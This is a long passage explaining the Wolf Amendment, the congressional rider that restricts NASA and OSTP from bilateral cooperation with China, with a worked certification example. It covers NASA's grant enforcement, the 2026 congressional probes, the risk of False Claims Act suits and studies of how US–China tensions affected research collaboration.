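Subsection (d) requires the agency to send the certification to both Appropriations Committees and the FBI "no later than 30 days prior to the activity in question". The agency does not need the committees' approval. The Supreme Court ruled out legislative vetoes in 1983, so a clause that let a committee block a certified activity would almost certainly be void. The committees can still object, ask questions and hold the activity against the agency when they write its next budget, as happened to OSTP in 2011.

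None of these changes settled the dispute between GAO and OLC. The certification lets OSTP lawfully hold most meetings without claiming a constitutional right to them, but an administration that accepts OLC's 2011 opinion can still argue that diplomacy needs no certification. If a court agreed, the rest of the ban would survive, because under section 504 of the 2026 act, striking down a provision or one of its applications leaves the others in force.

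The ban does not cover the Commerce Department, which includes the national standards institute and the weather and ocean agency, or the National Science Foundation, although the same division funds them. Both pay for far more research than OSTP does. Under a milder rule in Section 532, these two agencies and NASA, but not OSTP, must report every quarter to the Appropriations Committees on any official travel to China by their employees and its purpose.

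### One certification, step by step

Suppose NASA wants to invite six specialists from the Chinese space agency to a two-day meeting at Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland to compare ways of predicting where dead satellites will fall to Earth.

The ban's subsection (a) covers this meeting because it has two sides and NASA would pay its own staff to attend. Subsection (b) also applies, since Goddard is a NASA facility and the guests are officials. Adding the European and Japanese space agencies as full participants would resolve the problem under subsection (a), but subsection (b) would still apply because of the venue. Holding that larger meeting at a hotel might solve both problems, as long as NASA was not "utilizing" the hotel as a facility, which is open to legal interpretation.

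If NASA keeps the meeting as planned, its staff have to write an agenda they can certify. Re-entry forecasts depend on tracking data, and the US military does much of the tracking, so the specialists would have to keep to published orbits and methods and drop any software with commercial value. Staff would also check the six guests' names against US sanctions and other official findings on human rights.

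Subsection (a) forbids NASA to "plan" a bilateral programme, and the exception covers only activities that NASA has already certified. But the certification must describe the agenda, participants, place and time, and NASA cannot describe these without planning them. Congress can hardly have required a description while forbidding anyone to draft it, so internal preparation must be lawful. It is less clear whether NASA may negotiate the agenda and guest list with the Chinese agency before certification. To be cautious, NASA might ask the State Department to make the first contact.

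Next NASA consults the FBI, which may have concerns about a guest or the subject. The clause sets no deadline for the FBI's reply, so this stage could easily take longer than the formal notice period, and NASA has to finish it before it can certify anything.

A NASA official, presumably the Administrator or a delegate, then signs the certification. NASA sends it, with the description, to the House and Senate Appropriations Committees and the FBI. If it does so on 7 December 2026, the meeting can lawfully begin on 6 January 2027 at the earliest. If NASA hears nothing from the committees, it can proceed. Holding the meeting earlier would break the notice rule and risk a finding that NASA had violated the Antideficiency Act.

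Further cooperation after a successful meeting would require more certifications. If the two agencies wanted to sign an agreement to exchange scientific data, the Administrator would also have to make the separate certification that the permanent rule of 2000 requires. The exchange would be a new activity under the rider. A return visit to Beijing would need its own certification and would appear in the quarterly travel report. Congress has not specified whether one certification can cover a project that runs for years or whether NASA must certify it again when a new spending act takes effect.

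NASA has used this procedure for real activities, so it is a working exception, though a slow one.

### The deadline of 11 December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, NASA and OSTP are operating under a continuing resolution, because the 2026 act funded them only until 30 September. The resolution became law on 2 September and runs to 11 December. Section 526 remains in force under it, and the same law froze the proposed rule on federal grants to Chinese-linked research.

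The hypothetical meeting at Goddard would take place after that date, so NASA would certify it under one law and host it under another, or under an extension of the first. NASA would have to check on 6 January that the new text still contained the same exception. This risk is common with yearly riders, but it is small here because Congress seems unlikely to change the wording.

Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican, reported the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) from the House Appropriations Committee on 15 May. Its China clause is again section 526 and is worded identically to the 2026 act's, including the two tests, the 30-day deadline and the FBI provision. The bill also keeps the quarterly travel report under its old number.

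The House committee left the clause on NASA and OSTP unchanged but did change other China-related parts of the bill. It proposed $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on sensitive technology, up from $235 million in 2026. The bill still needs the Senate's agreement, but a clause that one chamber has carried over unchanged usually stays in the final text unless the other pushes to remove it.

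If Congress does not finish the bill by 11 December, it can pass another stopgap, which would again preserve the rider. If it passes nothing, most of NASA's work stops for lack of money. Even then, on the natural reading of the rider, the ban would still apply to any 2026 money that NASA holds in 2027. NASA can spend some of its appropriations over more than one year, and the rider restricts funds "made available by" the 2026 act without setting an end date.

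### Why a yearly clause has lasted fifteen years

Wolf's clause has stayed in law for nearly twelve years since he left Congress in January 2015. Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden all signed laws that contained it. It has lasted partly because Congress starts each year's spending bill from the previous year's text, and a rider that nobody objects to stays in. The fiscal 2012 and 2013 acts both barred money for ACORN, a network of community organisers that had shut down in 2010. Their sections on importing antique firearms and on exporting gun parts to Canada reappear, almost unchanged, in the 2026 act.

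Being part of larger spending bills also protects the clause. On 17 November 2011 the House passed the bill containing the 2012 version by 298 votes to 121, according to the congressional vote database Voteview (*112th Congress > House > Vote 853*, 2011). The bill had begun as the agriculture appropriation, but by then it also funded transport and housing and extended stopgap funding for other parts of the government. To vote against the China clause, a member would have had to vote against all of that, so the 298 votes are very weak evidence of how many members supported the ban. In 2013 the clause was in the same bill as the military budget, and in 2026 it was with funding for energy, water projects and the Interior Department.

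Congress does sometimes drop riders that organised groups oppose. Eight sections after the China clause, the 2013 act barred funding for the National Science Foundation's political science programme, except for projects that the director certified as promoting national security or American economic interests. Like the Wolf Amendment, this rider combined a prohibition with a certified exception. Political scientists campaigned against it, and Congress left it out the following year.

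Nobody has mounted a comparable campaign for cooperation with China in space. Fairly few scientists would gain, and many of them can work with Chinese colleagues through multilateral projects or with money from other agencies. Defenders of the clause can also answer complaints by pointing out that NASA may ask for an exception through certification. A member of Congress who proposed deleting the clause would have to defend a vote that opponents could describe as helping the Chinese military. The weak pressure for repeal and the political risk of proposing it probably do more to keep the clause in place than any enthusiasm for its text.

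*A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, from the space business newsletter Payload, covers an event that the Aerospace Corporation and George Washington University's Space Policy Institute held almost fifteen years after the first ban. Officials debated whether Congress should repeal the ban and what American cooperation with China in orbit should look like.

The ban is not in a permanent statute, so Congress could end it by leaving section 526 out of the next full-year appropriations act. In practice, the chairs of the House and Senate subcommittees that fund NASA would have to agree to omit it, or one chamber would have to prevail in the final negotiation. A floor amendment could also remove it. Ending the ban through a stopgap law would be harder, because Congress would have to write in an explicit exception.

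Congress could also keep the ban but narrow it by lowering the standard from "no risk" to one an official can honestly certify, exempting emergencies, or shortening the notice period. Or it could authorise a particular kind of cooperation in a separate law. Because the exemption date moves with each new act, that law would have to state expressly that it applies despite later riders, and a later Congress could still override it.

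Supporters of the ban have not made it permanent either, although the 2013 act shows how easily they could have. One of the act's provisions on firearms data applies "for fiscal year 2013 and thereafter". A permanent ban would not need yearly renewal, but under the Justice Department's reading of the Antideficiency Act it would lose some of its force, and renewal has so far required almost nothing of supporters.

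If Congress let the clause lapse, OSTP would face no special restriction on dealing with China, apart from any conditions attached to leftover money. NASA would return to roughly its 2010 position. It could talk and plan with China, but would still have to meet the certification rule of 2000 to sign an agreement.

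## 2013 to 2026: how NASA has enforced the ban

NASA's enforcement of the ban has become much stricter, although Congress has changed the clause very little since 2013. For about twelve years NASA wrote the ban into its grant conditions and mostly relied on universities to check their own compliance. Since September 2025 it has barred Chinese citizens from its sites and networks, begun monitoring grantees more actively, and reportedly warned some of them that joint papers with Chinese scientists could lead to a fraud suit.

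### How a limit on NASA became a condition on universities

The rider restricts what NASA may do with its money. It does not mention grants, universities or scientific papers, and a professor in Arizona who writes a paper with a colleague in Beijing is not obviously making NASA "implement" a bilateral programme. NASA dealt with this by contract, requiring every grant applicant to make a promise about China that goes further than the statute.

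NASA's rulebook for grantees, the Grant and Cooperative Agreement Manual, contains the promise. *U.S. House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, quotes the current wording and traces it to the 2014 manual. The applicant states that it is neither China nor a Chinese-owned company, and that it "will not participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally" with either. The promise also covers subrecipients, the institutions to which a grantee passes part of the money, and it applies even if no money goes to the Chinese side. The only exception is for activities for which NASA has told the applicant that it is seeking permission under the rider.

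NASA interprets the promise more narrowly than its wording. Read literally, it covers everything a university does, so a university with one exchange agreement in Shanghai could not honestly sign it. NASA's *PRC FAQ for ROSES*, a set of answers for applicants to its yearly call for space and earth science proposals, says the restriction applies only to NASA funds. A scientist may do research in China with National Science Foundation money and still hold a NASA grant, as long as no NASA money goes to the China project and nobody affiliated with a Chinese institution works on the NASA one.

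NASA also had to decide whether the ban covered Chinese universities. Its definition of a Chinese-owned company includes any company incorporated under Chinese law, but a university is not normally a company. In a circular of 26 September 2012, NASA (2012) announced that it considered Chinese universities "to be incorporated under the laws of the PRC", and so covered by the ban. Ropes & Gray finds no direct support for this interpretation in the rider's wording, and notes that NASA's guidebook for applicants did not include it until February 2021. But universities had notice of it before then. The University of California's *Restrictions on Funding Activities with the People's Republic of China (PRC)* (2020) told university staff about the 2012 circular and warned that federal prosecutors had begun to interpret the statute more strictly.

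NASA could have made the simpler argument that a state university is part of the Chinese state. That would probably be the stronger argument for most universities that American scientists work with, though not for private ones or joint ventures with foreign partners.

### What grantees may and may not do

NASA applies the ban to individuals according to who employs or hosts them, regardless of their citizenship. A Chinese citizen studying for a doctorate at an American university can work on a NASA grant, but an American citizen with a faculty post at a Chinese university cannot. *NASA Compliance Updates*, Northwestern University's 2026 guidance for researchers, applies the same test to visiting scholars. A Chinese citizen visiting from a university in Germany would probably be allowed to join a NASA project, but a visitor of any nationality from a university in Wuhan would not.

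| Activity under a NASA grant | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Paying a Chinese citizen enrolled only at a US university | Yes |
| Including someone who also holds a post at a Chinese university | No |
| Publishing a paper whose authors are all from the US and China | No |
| Publishing the same paper with an author from a third country | Generally yes |
| Using Chinese data that anyone can download | Yes |
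| Agreeing with a Chinese institute, even orally, to obtain its data | No |
| Attending a large multilateral conference in China | In some cases |
| Discussing science in general terms with Chinese researchers | Yes |
| Reviewing a Chinese team's manuscript on NASA-funded time | Yes, if the journal is not Chinese |
| Working with an institution in Hong Kong or Macau | No |
| Working with an institution in Taiwan | Yes |

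NASA allows general scientific discussions on the grounds that they are not a "policy, program, order, or contract". OSTP could have used this narrow reading of the clause in 2011 but did not. NASA does not apply it to papers, although a paper is not plainly any of those four things either.

Because the statute applies to "bilateral" work, adding a third country generally makes a forbidden collaboration permissible. A team from Ohio and Beijing can usually publish together if it adds a co-author in France, even though the Beijing scientists learn just as much as they would have without one.

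The answers in NASA's *PRC FAQ for ROSES* (2019) are almost the same as the current ones, and the main addition since then is a question about Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The grant condition also lets grantees buy commercial supplies from Chinese companies, according to a clause reproduced by NASA Nebraska Space Grant, which distributes NASA money to colleges in that state.

Universities were supposed to tell their scientists about the restriction. *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, a May 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, gives the example of Michigan State University, whose grants office promised in 2020 to paste the restriction into an email to the lead scientist on each application. The committee found that NASA did no systematic checking after it made an award.

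### The Kepler conference of 2013

The best-known dispute over the ban began when NASA staff applied it too broadly. Astronomers planned to meet at NASA's Ames Research Center in California from 4 to 8 November 2013 to discuss results from Kepler, a NASA space telescope that searched for planets around other stars. Ames turned down Chinese applicants, including some who worked at American universities. An Ames official told them by email that a law passed in March prohibited NASA from hosting any Chinese citizen at its facilities.

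This was not in the law. The 2013 rider, like the earlier versions, covered "official Chinese visitors", and a postdoctoral researcher at Yale is not visiting on behalf of the Chinese government.

Ames had reasons to be nervous. In March 2013 the FBI had arrested a Chinese researcher who had worked as a contractor at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, as he was about to fly to Beijing. Wolf had publicised the case as a possible theft of secrets. The researcher pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for misusing a NASA laptop, and prosecutors did not show that he had taken anything secret. Before the plea, Bolden had told Wolf's subcommittee that he was suspending new access to NASA sites for citizens of China and several other countries while the agency reviewed its security.

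The Guardian reported the exclusions in early October. Debra Fischer, an astronomer at Yale, withdrew from the conference because Ames had rejected a researcher in her group. Geoffrey Marcy of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the most successful planet hunters of the time, called the ban "completely shameful and unethical" and said he could not attend. He pointed out that the meeting was about planets trillions of miles away. Other astronomers called for a boycott, and some senior astronomers withdrew their whole research groups.

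Wolf wrote to Bolden on 8 October that Ames had misread the law. He said the clause mainly restricted bilateral meetings and activities with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies, and did not restrict individual Chinese nationals unless they were acting as official representatives of their government. He suggested that the confusion might come from the limits on access that Bolden had imposed that spring.

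Bolden agreed that Ames had made a mistake. He blamed mid-level managers who had acted without asking headquarters, after a period in which Congress had paid close attention to foreign visitors. NASA could not write to the applicants at once because the federal government had shut down on 1 October. When the government reopened later that month, the applicants learned that NASA had reversed the decision and that they could attend if they passed the usual checks on foreign visitors.

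Wolf's letter is good evidence of what he meant by the hosting clause, though it does not bind NASA or a court. It is hard to reconcile with NASA's grant rules. An astronomer employed by Peking University who speaks at a conference about her own work is probably not an official representative of the Chinese government, so under Wolf's test she could have attended the meeting at Ames. But under the 2012 circular, a NASA grantee who wrote a paper with her alone would count as collaborating with China.

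Wolf was dissatisfied with NASA's security in general. In his foreword to the select committee's report, he recalls that Congress ordered an outside review in 2013. The review, by the National Academy of Public Administration, documented serious failings in how NASA controlled access and held staff accountable. NASA restricted its circulation, and Wolf protested.

### Cooperation that NASA has been able to certify

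NASA has rarely used the certification procedure. It told the select committee that it had made fewer than 50 certifications, which covered conferences, bilateral meetings and some work in science and aeronautics. That averages at most three or four a year since November 2011, when certification became possible. Three exchanges related to Chinese space missions became public.

In January 2019 China's Chang'e-4 became the first spacecraft to land on the far side of the Moon. NASA wanted to know how much dust a landing throws up, which affects the design of future landers, and its Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter carried an instrument that might detect the plume. China supplied the time and place of the landing. NASA could not get the orbiter into the best position in time, but it looked for traces afterwards and later photographed the lander. The exchange needed a certification because it was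 a bilateral arrangement between space agencies. NASA had made "no risk" easier to certify by limiting the exchange to a few facts about the landing and to observations that NASA would publish. The two agencies also agreed to present any significant findings to a United Nations space committee in Vienna.

In early 2021, NASA and China's space agency exchanged data to avoid collisions between spacecraft orbiting Mars. China's Tianwen-1 entered orbit on 10 February, a day after a probe from the United Arab Emirates, and NASA already had several orbiters there. Steve Jurczyk, NASA's acting Administrator, told House appropriators in March that China had provided its spacecraft's orbital data so that NASA could calculate whether any of the spacecraft might come too close to each other. NASA described this as part of wider coordination with the Emirates, India and the European Space Agency. It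 could perhaps have argued that the whole effort was multilateral and therefore outside the ban, but the two agencies exchanged the data directly, and NASA appears to have relied on certification.

The third case concerned researchers with NASA grants. Chang'e-5 brought back about 1.7 kilograms of lunar rock and soil in December 2020, the first samples since the 1970s, and China later invited foreign scientists to apply for some. An American who applied using NASA money would have had to sign a loan agreement with a Chinese government body, which the grant rules forbid. In late 2023 NASA certified to Congress that it intended to let NASA-funded researchers apply, and told the researchers that this permission covered only the Chang'e-5 samples. In April 2025 China's space agency announced that seven institutions outside China would receive samples, including Brown University and Stony Brook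 University in the United States.

The three activities were narrow, and the United States had an obvious interest in each. Refusing the data in 2021 would have put NASA's orbiters at slightly greater risk. It is less clear that NASA could have certified an open-ended research partnership, because nobody can predict what two teams of scientists will share over several years.

### September 2025: Chinese citizens lose access to NASA

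On 10 September 2025 Bloomberg News reported that NASA had begun to exclude Chinese citizens who held valid US visas. Some had discovered on 5 September that they could no longer log in to NASA's systems or join meetings about their work. They included contractors, graduate students and university scientists. NASA's press secretary, Bethany Stevens, confirmed that the agency had restricted Chinese nationals' access to its facilities, materials and networks, and said the purpose was to protect its work.

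The exclusion resembled the one that Wolf and Bolden had called a mistake in 2013, but this time headquarters defended it. NASA presented it as an internal security measure, which is a sounder legal basis than the rider. The rider has no provision on citizenship, but an agency has wide discretion over who enters its buildings and uses its computers. At the time, Sean Duffy, the acting Administrator, was describing the return to the Moon as a second space race with China.

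The measure did not change the grant rules. Northwestern University still told its researchers in 2026 that Chinese citizens with no Chinese affiliation could work on NASA projects. A Chinese doctoral student there can therefore be paid from a NASA grant but may be unable to use the NASA supercomputer or attend the NASA meeting that the project depends on.

NASA's contractors have had to choose their own tests for whom to restrict. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore, which runs science operations for the Hubble and James Webb telescopes, based its test on location. In August 2026, it announced that it had blocked users in China from three online platforms where astronomers analyse telescope data on the institute's computers, and that VPNs would not get around the block (STScI, 2026). The restriction applies to an American working in Beijing but not to a Chinese citizen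 working in Paris. The data archive remains open to everyone, so astronomers in China can still download the observations and analyse them on their own computers.

### The letters of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, Senator Charles Grassley and Representative John Moolenaar wrote to NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, about award 80NSSC23K0265 (Grassley and Moolenaar 2026). Grassley, an Iowa Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House Select Committee on China. NASA had made the award to Arizona State University, which passed part of the money to Stanford.

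The letter concerned a 2024 paper about how iron bonds with lighter elements inside planets. Stanford professor Wendy Mao wrote it with another Stanford researcher and a scientist at the University of Science and Technology of China. The paper credited NASA for funding and the Chinese university's supercomputing centre for computing time. Because no author was from a third country, the collaboration was bilateral under NASA's published rule.

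Grassley and Moolenaar also alleged that Mao had held a position at the Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research in China while working on research funded by the Energy Department. The centre belongs to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, and the Commerce Department put it on its list of restricted foreign entities in 2020. The Chinese co-author of the 2024 paper did not work for the centre, so the affiliation and the paper are separate possible breaches.

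The two chairmen asked NASA eight questions and gave it two weeks to answer. They wanted records of the award, data on other awards for fiscal years 2015 to 2026, NASA's internal legal guidance, and the number of grants it had suspended or ended over the ban since 2015. In a parallel letter to FBI Director Kash Patel, Grassley and Moolenaar (2026) asked how many requests the bureau had received, how it assessed them, and whether it tracked suspected violations that it referred to NASA.

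Both letters refer to an "FBI-certified" waiver, and the select committee's later report repeats the idea, although NASA certifies and the FBI only advises. The difference matters for determining who is responsible for the low number of certifications.

In response, NASA handed over documents and reviewed the award. According to the select committee, NASA found that Arizona State had repeatedly certified that the project involved no collaboration with China, and that the 2024 paper was then reported to NASA as one of the project's results. NASA also acknowledged that Mao had not disclosed her affiliation with the Chinese centre. It concluded that several of the certifications appeared to be false and broke the terms of the award. The committee gives no response from either university, and NASA's conclusion does not establish that whoever signed the certifications knew they were false.

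The committee's report gives NASA's count of certifications but no figures from the FBI. It recommends that NASA clearly label its enquiries to the bureau as Wolf Amendment requests, so that nobody mistakes them for routine correspondence. This suggests some may have been hard to recognise.

### The committee's search for joint papers

The select committee's staff then looked for similar cases by searching a database of scientific publications since 2015 for papers that acknowledged NASA and had authors only from the United States and China. They found more than 2,000. After reading the acknowledgements, they removed papers that had only used NASA's public data and papers with very long author lists. This left "hundreds" that the committee regards as potential violations, though it gives no exact number.

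The committee contrasts the hundreds of papers with the fewer than 50 certifications. The gap shows that the certification system missed much of what grantees were doing, but it is weaker evidence of whether NASA acted in good faith, because NASA had nothing to certify if a university had promised that there was no Chinese partner.

The committee sees a "strong presumption" that NASA funded the joint work when a paper credits NASA and has only American and Chinese authors. The presumption is a reasonable basis for asking questions, but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out two ways it can be wrong. A postdoctoral researcher may do all the work in the United States, take a job in China, and list the new employer when the paper appears. A professor may spend half of her time on a NASA grant and the other half on unrelated research with a Chinese partner. The firm complains that the committee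 addressed neither case.

The report describes other cases in which it was unclear whether the ban applied. Two Texas A&M University researchers also listed Chinese affiliations on a NASA-funded paper, and the committee could not say whether work done entirely in Texas counted as bilateral. In another case, the partner was the British University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo, which operates under Chinese law. A third paper used public data from the Japanese space agency. The committee doubts that this made the collaboration multilateral, and the doubt seems justified because downloading public data does not make its owner a partner.

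The committee nevertheless claims that NASA's guidance was clear. It was clear on papers with authors from only two countries, and the committee found that NASA's FAQ was online by March 2013. A university that reported such a paper to NASA as a grant result has little excuse for not knowing the rule.

Some of the most awkward examples involve NASA's own employees. A 2026 paper on satellite images of the Earth had one author at NASA headquarters and another at the University of Hong Kong. A 2020 paper on plasma physics had authors at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close ties to the Chinese military. In these cases the government does not need the grant condition or the disputed promise, because the rider covers the money NASA uses to pay its employees. If they took part in bilateral work without a certification, NASA itself may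 have violated the Antideficiency Act.

In the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026), Moolenaar praised NASA for cooperating and for admitting where it had fallen short. The committee was much harder on universities. It urged NASA to bar repeat offenders from federal awards for at least a year, asked NASA's inspector general to investigate Arizona State and Stanford, and called for a joint task force with the Justice Department to review the hundreds of papers. In his foreword, Wolf demands criminal, civil and administrative penalties for violations.

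### How the False Claims Act works

The main civil remedy is the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law that lets the government sue anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. For a grant, the claim is usually a request for payment. It can be false because the work was never done or because the recipient broke a condition it had promised to keep.

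The government does not have to prove intent to defraud. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A university that signs the China promise without asking its scientists anything is at more risk than one that asked and got a false answer. A scientist who gave the false answer can be liable for causing the university's claim.

A defendant who loses pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, which in 2025 ranged from about $14,000 to $28,600. The main dispute is often the size of the loss, with defendants arguing that the government got most of the research it paid for. But in 2012 a federal appeals court in New York upheld damages based on the full amount of a research training grant, because the government had not received the programme it had agreed to fund. On that approach, a university that drew down a $600,000 NASA grant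 in ten payments could owe $1.8 million in damages and at least $140,000 in penalties.

Private individuals, such as a former student or a rival professor, can also sue on the government's behalf and receive between 15 and 30 per cent of whatever it recovers. The court keeps the suit secret, often for more than a year, while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over, so a university may not know that it is being sued.

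State universities have some protection. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that a private person cannot use the False Claims Act to sue a state, and courts often treat a public university as part of the state. This does not necessarily protect the university's professors. The select committee also points to the newer Administrative False Claims Act, which lets agencies pursue smaller cases themselves if the Justice Department declines to.

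Before 2026 the government had used fraud law at least once to enforce the Wolf Amendment. In December 2024 the University of Delaware paid about $715,000 to settle allegations that it had not disclosed a professor's ties to China when it received a NASA grant in 2020. The government said the professor worked for a Chinese university, had joined a Chinese programme for recruiting scientists, and had received Chinese research money. It argued that the university's failure to disclose these ties had caused NASA to violate the ban. Ohio State University had paid more than $875,000 in 2022 over similar allegations involving NASA and two other funders. The Justice Department's announcement of the Ohio State settlement did not mention the Wolf Amendment, though the select committee suspects that the amendment played a part.

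Both cases involved undisclosed jobs and funding, which a jury would easily understand as deception. Neither rested on a joint paper alone. A suit based only on a paper would be harder to win, because the authors publicly list their names, employers and NASA grant number, which is evidence against concealment.

### The warnings to grantees in 2026

By spring 2026 NASA was contacting grantees about their papers. Kristin West of COGR, an association of research universities, said NASA had told some grantees that they might be sued under the False Claims Act (Rock-Torcivia 2026, *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*). NASA replied that it had adopted no new interpretation and had applied the restriction consistently since 2011. It also said it had set up a "rigorous research security program" the previous autumn, with active monitoring and close coordination with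 law enforcement.

NASA is right that the text of its rules has hardly changed, but its claim to have applied them consistently is hard to reconcile with the select committee's finding that for years it did not check for breaches. NASA at first left universities to enforce the rule, then began looking for breaches itself and applied the rule to papers that grantees had been reporting openly.

Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China* relays a NASA reminder to all award recipients. The reminder bars them from writing papers with authors from Chinese universities unless the work is multilateral, and from sharing NASA-funded research data directly with those universities, including through computer systems. If a recipient breaks the rules, NASA can disallow costs, terminate the award, or refer the recipient for suspension or debarment, which generally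 bars it from grants and contracts across the federal government.

The threat of False Claims Act liability greatly increases the risk for a scientist. NASA's FAQ discusses joint papers mainly in terms of page charges, the fees that journals ask authors to pay, so a mistake might have cost a few thousand dollars. Under the False Claims Act, damages may reach three times the value of the whole grant. The threat is also more credible than the one officials face under the Antideficiency Act, which is not known to have led to a prosecution. The Justice Department recovers billions of dollars under the False Claims Act in a typical year, mostly from health care companies.

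The warnings also make it easier for the government to prove that a defendant acted knowingly, which the Supreme Court held in 2023 depends on what the defendant believed at the time. Before 2026 a professor could plausibly say she thought a small joint paper fell outside her NASA grant. That argument is much weaker if NASA has sent her a letter about exactly that issue.

For older papers, grantees have a reasonable defence. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that a broken condition counts only if it was material, meaning it would have influenced the government's decision to pay. If the government regularly pays despite knowing about such breaches, that is strong evidence they were not material. Grantees listed joint papers in their progress reports, and NASA kept funding them. The government would answer that nobody at NASA had read the lists closely enough to know, and the select committee's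 criticism of NASA's monitoring supports this. It is not clear which side would win.

Jenny (2026), who supervises the Justice Department's civil fraud lawyers, gave written testimony to the House Science Committee on 24 June in *Statement for the Record*. According to the law firm Sidley, she named undisclosed foreign funding as one of three priorities for grant cases and mentioned the China certification that NASA requires. *House Science Republicans Examine Grant Fraud* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the committee's Democrats called the hearing a distraction and an excuse to cut spending.

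No suit over the Arizona State award appears to have become public, although a whistleblower's suit could still be under seal. The award runs until the end of December 2026, after which NASA will have no payments left to withhold. The government normally has six years from a false claim to sue under the act, so it could bring a case over payments made after the 2024 paper until at least 2030.

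## What the ban has done to research, security and China's space programme

NASA has enforced the ban more strictly since 2025 on the assumption that it protects American technology. Critics say it scares scientists away from work that the law allows, and people on both sides make claims about what it has done to China. No study seems to have isolated the ban's effect on research, security or China's space programme, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Such a study would be hard to design because the ban covered all NASA-funded science at once, NASA rarely checked for breaches until 2025, and from 2018 other parts of the government put much heavier pressure on scientists with Chinese partners.

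### What scientists gave up

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful work for fear that someone will call it unlawful. Here it would reduce work that NASA permits, such as papers with both Chinese and French co-authors, projects that the National Science Foundation pays for, or jobs for Chinese citizens who hold no post in China. A NASA grantee who drops a two-country paper with a Beijing laboratory is obeying the rule as NASA interprets it, so that loss is a direct result of the ban rather than a chilling effect.

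There is a little direct evidence of such losses. The best-known case is the Kepler conference of 2013, although there NASA's own staff went further than the law required. Northwestern University's guidance includes a question about what to do if "a Chinese national" is working on a NASA project, but the answer is about people affiliated with Chinese institutions. It warns that NASA will not pay further instalments of a grant while they remain on the project. A laboratory head who also confused nationality with affiliation might turn down a student whom NASA would have allowed. Nobody appears to have counted how often that happens.

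NASA's count of fewer than 50 certifications doesn't show how much cooperation the ban has prevented, because it leaves out requests that the FBI or NASA's lawyers discouraged and scientists who never asked. The two countries' space agencies exchanged orbital data for their Mars spacecraft in 2021, so Payload overstates the ban's effect when it reports that talks between them have completely stalled. The House Select Committee on China found hundreds of joint papers, which suggests that many grantees were not deterred even from work that NASA forbids.

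Publication counts show no clear effect of the ban. *Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science* (2014) names the ban as an influence, but the growth in joint papers it describes took place in the 2000s, before the ban. Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, counted articles from 2016 to 2021 in Web of Science, a large journal index. Papers with both American and Chinese authors fell from 2.71 per cent of world output in 2019 to 2.36 per cent in 2021, while the China–Europe share kept growing. The US–China share fell in most fields but rose in space science, where NASA funding matters more than in almost any other field.

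If the rider had caused most of the damage, space science should have suffered more than other fields. However, Wagner and Cai count any paper that involves both countries as US–China work, even if ten countries took part. Astronomers often publish in large international teams, which NASA allows, so the ban could have pushed scientists out of two-country projects and into larger ones even as the count of joint papers rose. The data also start five years after the ban, so they would miss a drop in 2011 or 2012.

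The closest thing to a measurement of the chilling effect comes from medicine. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding and began investigations that mostly concerned China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. It tracked both groups from 2015 to 2021. Relative to the other group, the China group's output of papers fell by 2.1 per cent after the investigations began, and citations to its papers fell by 10.1 per cent. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money.

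Disclosed cases involved 214 scientists by July 2021, well under one per cent of the China group, so the investigations probably affected many people who were not investigated. The team also interviewed 12 scientists, who described lost NIH funding, fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and a reluctance to start new projects with China. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these experiences were.

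NIH allowed its grantees to work with Chinese partners as long as they disclosed foreign support, so scientists who gave up such work were mostly giving up something lawful. Under the rider, by contrast, a fall in two-country papers would reflect both compliance and fear. Some NIH cases also ended in lost jobs and a few in criminal investigations, whereas NASA for years did almost nothing to grantees who broke its rule.

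Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, found a similar pattern across science and engineering. They matched 6,926 American-based scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all from elsewhere. After the tensions of 2018, the scientists with Chinese colleagues received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the others. Many changed topics, which made up for part of the loss, except for scientists in the most sensitive fields, those of Asian descent and those early in their careers. The study cannot show how much of the gap came from agencies refusing applications and how much from scientists not applying.

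Neither study could have detected the rider's own effect, because both compare the years before and after 2018 and the rider was in force throughout. Any effect it had on collaboration between 2011 and 2018 is already in their baseline. Scientific American fairly cites the NIH study to illustrate a "chilling effect" on US–China research in general, but the study does not measure the effect of the NASA ban.

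Surveys give better evidence of the reasons. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The Justice Department was then at the end of its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that had led to criminal charges against about two dozen academics. Sixty-five per cent of respondents worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid applying, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures.

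The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. People also reported what they wished or intended to do, and many probably kept applying for grants because they had no other way to fund their laboratories. Still, the fear of making mistakes on forms is relevant to NASA, which requires a signed promise about China with every grant application.

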